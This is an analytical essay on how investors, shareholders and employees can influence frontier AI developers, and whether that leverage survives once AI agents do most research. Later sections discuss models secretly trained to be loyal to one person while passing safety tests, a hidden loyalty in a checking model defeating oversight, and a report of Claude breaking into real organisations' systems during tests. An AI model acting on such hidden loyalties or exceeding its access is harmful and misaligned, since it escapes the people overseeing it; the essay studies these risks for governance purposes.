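OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation gave Microsoft a chance to use its veto. The Japanese investment group SoftBank was leading a new funding round that depended on the conversion closing by the end of 2025. GeekWire describes the funding as unable to proceed without the conversion, but that spring SoftBank had said only that it could cut its investment from up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI missed the deadline.

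Microsoft had "zero voting rights", but its approval rights covered the conversion, as its executive Michael Wetter testified in a deposition. Microsoft could not make OpenAI restructure, but OpenAI needed its approval to get SoftBank's money, and the deadline was getting closer as they negotiated. On 11 September 2025 the two companies signed a preliminary agreement that gave them 45 days to settle the terms.

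Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, estimated that OpenAI was worth $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A lower valuation favored Microsoft because it was exchanging a limited claim on profits for a percentage of the company. A hypothetical $50 billion claim, for example, would convert to a third of the company at a $150 billion valuation but only 14% at $353 billion. The preliminary agreement gave Microsoft 32.5%, which SoftBank's round later diluted to 27%.

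The deal closed on 28 October. It removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. SoftBank got the conversion it had asked for, and OpenAI got SoftBank's money. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on new computing work, which gave OpenAI more freedom to choose its suppliers. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. The nonprofit received a 26% stake and the control rights that the attorneys general had pressed for. Nadella acknowledged on the stand that Microsoft now owned more of the business than the nonprofit did.

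Microsoft also removed a threat to its investment. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access to later models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. The nonprofit could use this power if it feared that its most powerful models would end up serving a large company's profits. Now an independent panel has to make any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology through 2032 whatever the panel decides. This is the clearest case of an investor using an approval right to weaken a board.

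Microsoft's leverage has since shrunk. OpenAI's revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and it now buys computing power from several companies. In 2026 the partners amended their agreement again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and letting OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest backers, have put in far more money than Microsoft gave OpenAI, but they have fewer formal rights. The final figures in the IPO prospectus show that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic when trading began, worth about $161 billion at the offer price, and Google held 13.4%, worth $147 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). All of these shares are non-voting Class N stock, though Delaware law would normally let the holders vote on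 a change that made their class of shares worse.

| | Microsoft at OpenAI | Amazon at Anthropic | Google at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 27% after the 2025 deal | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Could it block a restructuring? | Yes, in 2025 | No such right reported | No such right reported |
| What did further money depend on? | $100 million in revenue, by Altman's account | Computing capacity | Revenue targets |
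| Limit on its stake | None reported | Notes convert only up to 12% | 15% |
| Computing the developer must buy | $250 billion | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

Google's and Amazon's conditions on future funding for Anthropic resemble Microsoft's in 2022, except that these are in writing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google had pledged up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on milestones. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie this $30 billion to revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets and large parts of the contracts, so outsiders can't tell how hard the targets are to meet.

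Both backers have also accepted limits on how much they own. Amazon holds loan notes that it can convert into shares only while its stake is at or below 12%. It chose not to waive this limit for the listing, although full conversion would have given it 23.6% of the company. Google's agreement has a similar ceiling. If its $10 billion purchase at the listing had taken it past an ownership threshold, part of the money would have become a loan instead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Both companies probably accepted these limits because competition authorities pay closer attention to large stakes. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she ran the US Federal Trade Commission, said they created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

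Amazon and Google probably have more influence over Anthropic as suppliers and distributors than as shareholders. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these three companies can see its pricing, may learn things that help their own models, and may give other customers priority for scarce chips.

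But each investor would reduce the value of its own stake if it used this power harshly. If Amazon restricted Anthropic's computing and Anthropic lost 10% of its value as a result, Amazon's stake would be worth $16 billion less. Amazon would also lose some of the fees it earns from selling Claude. A threat to deliver chips slightly more slowly or bargain harder over fees would be much more believable than a threat to cut Anthropic off, and outsiders might never hear about it.

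Anthropic also has no urgent need for cash. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The listing, including sales to chip and cloud companies at the same price, then brought in well over $100 billion more. An investor who threatened to withhold the next $5 billion would therefore have little leverage. Anthropic is more vulnerable in the longer term, because Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If revenue stopped growing, it would need outside money again, and whoever supplied it could ask for a great deal.

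### Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders

People who buy shares on a stock exchange cannot negotiate their own contracts. They get votes only if the company sells shares that have them, and the founders of most listed frontier developers have more votes than they do.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, because their shares carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta with around 13% of the shares. Before SpaceX listed, Elon Musk had about 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes. SpaceX took over xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026 and raised $75 billion on the stock market in June, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Shareholders who dislike xAI's models cannot sell their stake in xAI without also selling their stake in SpaceX's rocket business.

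Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also has extra votes, because two charities that own Anthropic shares have given him an irrevocable right to vote them. A founder who gives shares to charity doesn't always give up the votes. Anthropic told investors in its filing that it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that excuses a company from some requirements for independent directors.

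Founders usually defend these arrangements as protection from short-term pressure, which would help a founder who wanted to delay a dangerous model. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Anthropic has long said its safety mission needs this kind of control. But the same votes would also protect a founder who wanted to ignore a danger. Whether Zuckerberg is cautious or reckless, other shareholders cannot overrule him and can only sell their shares.

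Big investors have complained about unequal voting rights for years without much success. S&P Dow Jones Indices barred newly listed companies with several share classes from the S&P 500 in 2017, then dropped the rule in 2023. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. The most sought-after companies can insist on founder control because investors will buy their shares anyway, so the difference doesn't show that founder control makes companies better.

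### How shareholders voted on AI

Shareholders can put proposals to a company's annual meeting. AI became a regular subject in late 2023 and 2024, with results like these:

| Company | Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | A report on AI and misinformation | About 21% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | A board committee on AI | About 10% |
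| Meta | May 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | About 17% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | About 18% |
| Microsoft | December 2024 | A report on the sources of AI training data | About 36% |

At Meta and Alphabet, these percentages understate support among ordinary shareholders. Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal that wins 70% of the other 39% gets only 27.3% of the total and fails. It would fail even if every other shareholder supported it.

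The misinformation proposal at Meta got 17% of the total vote, but if everyone voted and Zuckerberg opposed it, about 44% of the outside votes supported it. The equivalent figure at Alphabet is about 37%. At Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, a very similar proposal got only 21%. Meta's shareholders may have been more worried because Meta runs social networks, where false AI-generated posts would spread.

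Most shareholders at Microsoft and Amazon voted no, so founder control cannot explain the results there. Large fund managers tend to side with the board unless a company is doing badly, and these companies were doing very well. Even a majority vote would not have forced the directors to act, since American shareholder proposals are normally advisory.

None of the five proposals asked a company to delay a model or build it more slowly. A proposal that did might never reach a vote, because American rules let companies leave out proposals about their "ordinary business", and the timing of a product release fits that category closely. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, stopped ruling on most disputes over leaving out proposals for that season's meetings, which made it easier for companies to exclude those they disliked.

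### Do investors push for speed?

Nearly all the conditions that investors have attached to their funding reward growth. Microsoft wanted revenue, as Google does now, and SoftBank wanted a company structure that could pay larger returns. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 targeted a $92 billion return, seven times its investments of about $13 billion.

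OpenAI had designed its cap on returns to limit this kind of ambition. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". A footnote in a memo to Microsoft's board showed the $92 billion cap increasing by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. The nonprofit was to receive whatever remained after the investors had been paid, so the growing cap gave it a reason to want large profits early. Until the 2025 deal abolished it, the cap may have done more to hurry OpenAI than to restrain it.

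Long computing contracts also put pressure on a developer to grow faster, even if its suppliers never ask it to, because it has to pay the bills either way. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a combined $231 billion "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly over the two contracts, that is nearly $28 billion a year, or about two-fifths of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate. It also has a $42 billion agreement with the chip company Broadcom, which lends it the rent for its chips at 9% interest. The interest is added to the debt, so a fully drawn loan would grow by almost $4 billion in the first year. The rate rises to 13% during a contractual "Breach Period".

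Rosenbacke and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that capital "bets on speed" and prevents the companies from slowing down. A developer that paused training could use its chips to serve existing customers or do safety research, and it would owe the same amount. The contracts make a fall in revenue expensive, but a short pause in training might not reduce revenue if rivals paused too. If rivals kept training, customers would soon start to leave for better models. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic takes this view in its filing. The company accepts outside evaluators but treats a slowdown as something the whole industry must do together, and it describes using AI to improve AI as necessary for keeping up with rivals.

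It is also hard to separate what investors want from what founders want. Altman was promising Microsoft quick profits before Microsoft set any revenue goal, and Anthropic's founders signed the computing contracts themselves. Ambitious founders look for investors who share their ambition. Investors may mainly make the plan harder to abandon, because a chief executive who becomes worried in 2028 will still have to pay for the chips ordered in 2026.

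An investor could use the same tools for caution, for example by releasing money only after a model had passed an outside safety test. None of the funding conditions reported from the Musk case or from Anthropic's contracts works like this, although the blacked-out passages could contain one that does. Microsoft had a formal chance to slow OpenAI down, because the two companies shared a safety board that reviewed models before release. But Kokotajlo said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval.

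Microsoft's refusal to supply cheap computing in 2017 might have delayed one OpenAI project if Google had not stepped in. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI arguably slowed Microsoft's own AI work more than any other developer's, because Nadella had to take scarce computing power from his own AI teams to give it to OpenAI.

### Funds that own the whole market

There is a serious argument that the largest investors should want AI developers to be cautious. Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and index fund managers own a slice of nearly every large company. If an AI developer causes a disaster, its shareholders bear only part of the cost, and banks, airlines, hospitals and insurers bear much of the rest. A fund invested in all of them cannot avoid the loss by selling its shares in any one company.

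Holding shares in many companies could change an investor's interests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and the other companies in a fund's portfolio are worth $60 trillion. Delaying a model would cost the developer 10% of its value, or $150 billion. An AI accident would cost the other companies 10% of theirs, or $6 trillion. The fund should favour the delay if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 2.5 percentage points, because 2.5% of $6 trillion is $150 billion. Someone who owned only the developer's shares would oppose the delay unless it protected the developer itself.

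The argument is weaker if the rest of the market also depends on AI. The same portfolio holds chipmakers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers, and investors have priced many of them on the assumption that AI will keep advancing quickly. If the delay also took 2% off the other companies' value, its total cost would rise from $150 billion to $1.35 trillion. The fund should then accept the delay only if it made the accident at least 22.5 percentage points less likely. How cautious these funds should be therefore depends mostly on how much of their other wealth relies on rapid AI progress, which was a lot at the end of 2026.

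The managers of these funds also have their own interests. They compete on low fees, so they employ few people to study any one company, and if one manager paid for a careful investigation of a developer, every competitor that held the same shares would benefit too. Clients compare returns over a few years, and those returns would not show that a fund had helped to prevent a disaster. A financial calculation also leaves out the people who would be hurt, even though some of them are the fund's own pensioners.

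An advantage of these funds is that they also own shares in a developer's rivals. A single company that slows down loses customers to the others, but a fund with shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic could press all of them at once, and it would not matter to the fund which one gained. The fund might be sued for this, because it would resemble a case already brought over coal. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three biggest index-fund managers, accusing them of using their stakes in coal companies to reduce production.

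Rosenbacke and colleagues make a more modest request of these investors. They want funds to ask every developer to say who can stop a dangerous decision, publish the names of those that fail to answer, and vote accordingly. They argue that companies using AI in medicine or banking need the same assurance, because an automated mistake can repeat a million times before anyone notices, and a portfolio has "no hedge for that". They describe this as a way to deploy AI faster and more safely. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may gain if investors take the advice.

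Asking questions would be easy for the funds, and it doesn't require them to outvote the founders, which they cannot do. Refusing to hold a developer's shares would be a stronger measure, but many index funds have promised to buy whatever is in the index. Investors with more freedom could refuse, but someone else would then buy the shares. The threat would matter only if a developer were short of willing buyers, and the demand for Anthropic's shares in November suggests that none of the leading developers is.

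### What the stock market changed at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026), buyers took 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to $93.5 billion. They got almost no control over the company, but they did get information and a right to sue if that information was misleading.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page October filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz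 thought the filing played down the danger, because it mentioned extinction only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI as an ordinary business risk. The number of pages doesn't settle whether it did, because companies list every risk they can think of to weaken the case of any investor who later sues.

Anthropic must now publish its accounts every quarter and report certain major events within days, including serious breaches of its own computer systems. OpenAI has not listed, so it has no such duty to the public. The rule on reporting events might not cover an incident in which Anthropic's models broke into somebody else's systems, unless it was large enough to matter to investors. Securities lawyers judge an incident by whether it affects the share price. Stock-market law does not require companies to publish their safety test results.

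The threat of lawsuits could make Anthropic more careful about what it promises. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a seriously misleading statement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic told investors that it tested its models thoroughly and an accident showed otherwise, it could owe them billions. This gives managers a reason to test as thoroughly as the filing claims, or to describe the testing more vaguely. It may also make them nervous about staff who speak freely. Anthropic had no public shareholders when Hubinger publicly doubted its readiness for superintelligence in September, but a company lawyer would now want to see a post like that in advance.

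A lawsuit over a slowdown would be much harder to win, because buyers can't easily claim to have been surprised. Anthropic told them about its duties as a public benefit corporation on the cover of its filing, and its chief executive had called for slower progress six weeks before the filing.

The listing will eventually let staff sell their shares on any weekday, rather than only in occasional sales that management organises. When it set the price, Anthropic (2026) announced that existing holders were selling only 23.6 million of the first 980 million shares (2.4%), worth just under $2 billion. Employees usually have to wait up to six months after a listing before they can sell. Once they can, management will no longer be able to use tender offers as leverage over them, and those who object to a decision will find it easier to resign. Employees with no such objection will also find it easier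 to leave, so Anthropic may lose some of its most experienced people for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic employees lose their special voting shares if they join a competitor, Rijo reports. The shares have no economic value, so this will not stop anyone from leaving, but it prevents people who go to a rival from voting on Anthropic's future.

The share price has been too erratic to show how investors react to talk of slowing down. It rose 17% on the first day, fell below $83 within a week, and stood about 45% above that price on 4 December, according to reports by the Associated Press and Fortune. Amodei published his second essay on pacing in the same month, but too much else happened to isolate its effect. Demand for the shares is more informative. Investors paid $93.5 billion for stock in a company whose chief executive had publicly said the industry must slow down, so either they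 thought a slowdown would do Anthropic little harm or they did not expect one. The second seems more likely, because the filing made any real slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

If investors came to expect a slowdown at Anthropic alone and its shares fell 10% from the offer price, the company would lose about $150 billion in market value. Shareholders could not dismiss Amodei for it, and the founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, so the pressure would come from inside the company. An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000, and could compare that loss with her colleagues'. Recruiting would also become more expensive. Anthropic can offer a new researcher $1 million in stock with about 12,000 shares at $83, but it would need nearly 17,000 at $60. A rival that had not slowed down could make the same offer with shares that were still rising.

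## Will these levers still work when AI does most of the research?

In 2023 OpenAI's directors gave way partly because almost all the staff had threatened to leave. Such a threat works only while the company needs the people who make it. AI agents already do part of the research at frontier developers, and if they did nearly all of it, a chief executive could lose the entire research staff and carry on.

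### Taking power without helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case, in which a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They start from the fact that seizing power has always required help from many people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to carry out instructions, so a coup can fail if too many of them refuse. A leader whose AI systems can do those jobs no longer needs their consent.

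They also argue that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to him. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him, and the models might pass every safety test and act on that loyalty only after an army had deployed them. Senior people at the company could also keep its best system to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning. If AI speeds up AI research, the gap between their system and everyone else's could grow quickly.

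The first step of the argument about coups also applies to a chief executive who only overrules his researchers. Today, anyone who wanted to give a model a hidden loyalty would probably need engineers to change the training and security staff to ignore the access logs. Any of them could refuse, resign or tell the directors. If AI agents did these jobs, the company would have fewer people who could refuse and fewer witnesses, and whistleblower protection is useless if no employee saw what happened.

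The argument holds only if AI is obedient as well as capable. Leaders who cannot be sure what their AI agents are doing, as was the case at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, still need people to check the agents. Researchers who learn to make AI reliably follow instructions will therefore lose some of their leverage, unless somebody has also decided whose instructions it follows.

### How much of the work has AI taken over?

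OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives the most detailed public figures. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

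These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that AI did 46% of the research. Researchers also changed what they delegated during the year, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models for users.

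People still supply most of the judgement. OpenAI wrote in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over the preceding six months, someone had to step in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about "AI slop" and credited humans with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

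Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's research and development that AI leads, meaning that AI does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Some of the ratings used in the measurement came from Claude, Anthropic's own model.

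AI assistance seems to be making research faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and its estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

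Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, got less impressive results when it tested six models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. Epoch is not a frontier developer, and its tasks include graphic design, but they also include planning research, which is closer to a senior AI researcher's work than fixing a bug is.

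However, Epoch's scores are rising quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65% of the available marks in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A model that scores 82% could still be unable to replace anyone if the missing 18% is what makes the work valuable.

A mass walkout at the end of 2026 would therefore still cripple a frontier developer, but the company's need for junior staff may already be falling. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information, in *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. OpenAI was still hiring fast in 2026, but it hopes to have an automated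 AI researcher by March 2028.

### How many people would have to leave?

Suppose 100 researchers work on a project, and managers will abandon it if output falls below half its usual level. If everyone contributes equally, more than 50 have to leave. Now let agents take over a fraction *a* of the work, and assume they carry on unsupervised after a walkout. The share of the staff who must leave is then

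*s* = 0.5 / (1 − *a*)

If managers would give in to a walkout once output fell by half, two-thirds of the staff would have to walk out when agents do a quarter of the work, and all of them when agents do half. If agents do more than half, even a complete walkout would not reduce output enough to make managers give in.

This formula treats human and machine work as interchangeable, which overstates how well agents can replace people. The opposite extreme is to assume that each kind of work is useless without the other. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, discusses this case for coding, where the work that isn't coding limits how much a team can produce, however fast AI writes code. If agents do 60% of the tasks and all 100 researchers concentrate on the other 40%, output can rise to at most 2.5 times its old level. More than 80 people would then have to leave for output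 to fall below half its old level.

| Assumption | Staff who must leave before automation | After agents take over 60% of tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agents' work can replace human work | More than 50 of 100 | Even all 100 are too few |
| The project needs both, and all 100 researchers stay on | More than 50 of 100 | More than 80 of 100 |
| The project needs both, and the company cuts the team to 40 | More than 50 of 100 | More than 20 of 40 |
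| A few people share a skill the project cannot do without | All 20 who have it | All 5 who still have it |

Managers may judge the project against its new, faster pace, or against the pace of rivals with similar agents. If they would abandon it at half the new output, 50 departures out of 100 would again be enough to stop it. Each departure also removes more output than it used to, because every researcher now directs a lot of machine work. Staff leverage could therefore rise for a while before it collapses.

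In the scenario in the table's last row, agents do the routine repairs on training runs, so juniors stop learning how to rescue a run that is going badly wrong. The five people who still know how could stop the project by themselves, and could act together much more easily than hundreds of colleagues could. But a company can afford to pay five people almost anything, and it can train others or remove the five people's access as soon as it suspects trouble.

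Access to computing power may matter as much as skill. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), and people close to the company said that researchers outside its main work on language models often got too little or none. As agents do more of the research, whoever allocates computing power decides which researchers have agents working for them.

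Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that people will become dispensable. He expects AI to take over anything that someone can specify as a task, while humans keep the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He points out that many software companies still need engineers even though AI writes nearly all their code. He also thinks this human bottleneck is good because it gives people points at which to intervene. His prediction is plausible for the next year or two. But he accepts that this division of work could end if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people, the situation that worries Davidson and colleagues.

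### Can directors keep up?

In October, OpenAI's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, which adds up to roughly 360 days of work per researcher between quarterly board meetings. Directors never read individual experiments, and they don't need to as long as a person still has to make a few large decisions. But they have difficulty getting reliable evidence before those decisions.

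Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that every developer publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Recent checks have been slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. At 1.9 times the old pace, those 16 weeks would bring as much progress as about 30 weeks did before.

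Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment of research speed. Directors presumably have a right to see it. But METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of it, and a part-time director is unlikely to do better.

Some checking is already far beyond what people could do by hand. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. At five minutes a transcript, one person working full time would need nearly six years to read them. Directors will have to rely on AI to check AI, and if management supplies the checking model, a hidden loyalty in that model could defeat the check. Directors could reduce that risk by having a second model from another developer check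 the same records.

Directors could also set conditions in advance for an automatic stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a fixed amount. A board could order training to stop automatically if an agent reached the internet without permission, and then take as long as it liked to decide whether to restart. Management would lose time while the board deliberated, so it would have a reason to provide good evidence quickly.

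The board would also have to decide what to do with the idle chips, since stopping one model may do little more than speed up the next. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, OpenAI used 59% less computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models, but its reinforcement learning on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of that drop.

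### Do rich developers still need anyone?

Rapid revenue growth also weakens investors' leverage, because a company that can pay for its next training run out of sales has little reason to accept their conditions. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at an eightfold yearly rate.

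A developer whose AI does most of the research may still need investors to keep expanding. If Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of computing commitments fell due evenly over eight years, they would cost $100 billion a year. With revenue flat at its third-quarter rate of about $70 billion a year, Anthropic would have to find at least $30 billion a year from its reserves or from outside, before paying for anything else. Another doubling of revenue would close the gap. Investors' leverage therefore depends on revenue growth slowing, or on developers' spending plans growing faster than their sales.

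Developers will find it harder to do without suppliers of chips, electricity and data centres. OpenAI expects computing power to limit research more as other bottlenecks ease, and AI agents can't quickly solve a chip shortage through better design, because factories take years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. A cloud provider could in principle switch off a developer's rented machines within a day, while a chipmaker can only withhold new chips, which would hurt the developer more with each generation.

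But these suppliers make money when developers build quickly, so they are much more likely to raise prices than to demand caution. A government could use this dependence for other purposes, as the United States has done with its controls on chip exports to China. So a developer that automates its research still depends on others, but leverage moves from people who might object to how a model behaves to companies that mainly want to be paid.

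### Using the leverage early

Developers have yet to make most of the decisions that could lead to lock-in, such as whether AI may build its successors without people in the loop, whose instructions those successors will follow, and who else will have access to them. These decisions will become urgent once AI can do most of the research, which is also when a developer will need its researchers least. If that happens around OpenAI's target date of March 2028, employees who wait for the most important decision before threatening to leave may no longer have any leverage.

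One argument for waiting is that evidence improves with time. Fewer than one in ten OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", although it asked nothing of their employer. Another serious incident might persuade far more people to support a real demand. A threat over a danger that most colleagues don't yet believe in would probably fail, and it would identify the organisers to management.

Waiting would be less risky if employees could obtain a commitment now that would still bind the company later. An ordinary promise would not be enough, because the company could drop it, as Google did with its limits on weapons work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson described a similar problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their account, European elites facing unrest could not calm it by promising to share their wealth, since everyone knew they could break the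 promise once the danger passed. They gave people the vote instead, because it was much harder to take back. For AI researchers, the equivalent would be a rule that someone else could enforce after the researchers had lost their leverage.

*AI-Enabled Coups* contains a list of candidates. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to:

- write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, including rules that the models themselves follow;
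- audit models for secret loyalties;
- share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that no small circle has them alone.

They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. They argue that preparation should start now because the safeguards need to be ready before AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

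The first proposal comes closest to replacing staff consent, because a model that refuses to help with an illegal order does what a reluctant engineer used to do, and it can't resign as an engineer might. But a chief executive could retrain the model, so the rule would also have to require several people to approve any change to what it refuses. Audits are a weaker safeguard, because nobody can yet be sure of finding a well-hidden loyalty that a designer has built into a model. Sharing the best systems would keep one group from getting too far ahead, but it would also give more people the means to cause harm.

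Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three stages that such rules could go through. A company first publishes who can stop what, then signs a contract that lets an outsider stop it, and finally a law makes the arrangement permanent. Publishing the rules takes little effort, but a company can easily abandon them. Employees with leverage would do better to press for a contract, such as one that forbids closed-loop self-improvement until an outside body has approved it. Narayanan considers such a loop a better target for regulation than computing power. OpenAI has said that it does not yet know how to get all the way to safe, full self-improvement, so it would lose little by agreeing now to wait for approval, but it could lose a great deal by agreeing in 2028 if it had a working system and a close rival by then.

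### Who would write the rules?

Nobody elected the employees of AI companies to write rules for everyone else, and many of them hold valuable equity. If they entrenched their own views about what AI should value, that would itself be a small lock-in. Rules about procedure, such as who must agree to a change in training and who can inspect the records, are easier to defend. Even these rules may turn out to be mistaken, so somebody needs the power to amend them, and it can't be the company's management alone. A legislature is the obvious choice, though it may act slowly or not at all.

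Enforcement is harder still. A contract with a state, like OpenAI's memorandum with California, can bind a developer after its staff have lost their leverage, but the two sides can agree to end that memorandum. A rule that covers only one company also leaves its competitors free to go ahead. A national government could bind every developer in the country, but Davidson and colleagues fear a coup by a head of state as much as one by the head of an AI company. An official who could give orders to a developer's AI would be as dangerous as the chief executive the official was meant to restrain. An enforcer would be safer if it could halt a training run or a deployment but could not start one or tell the AI what to do.
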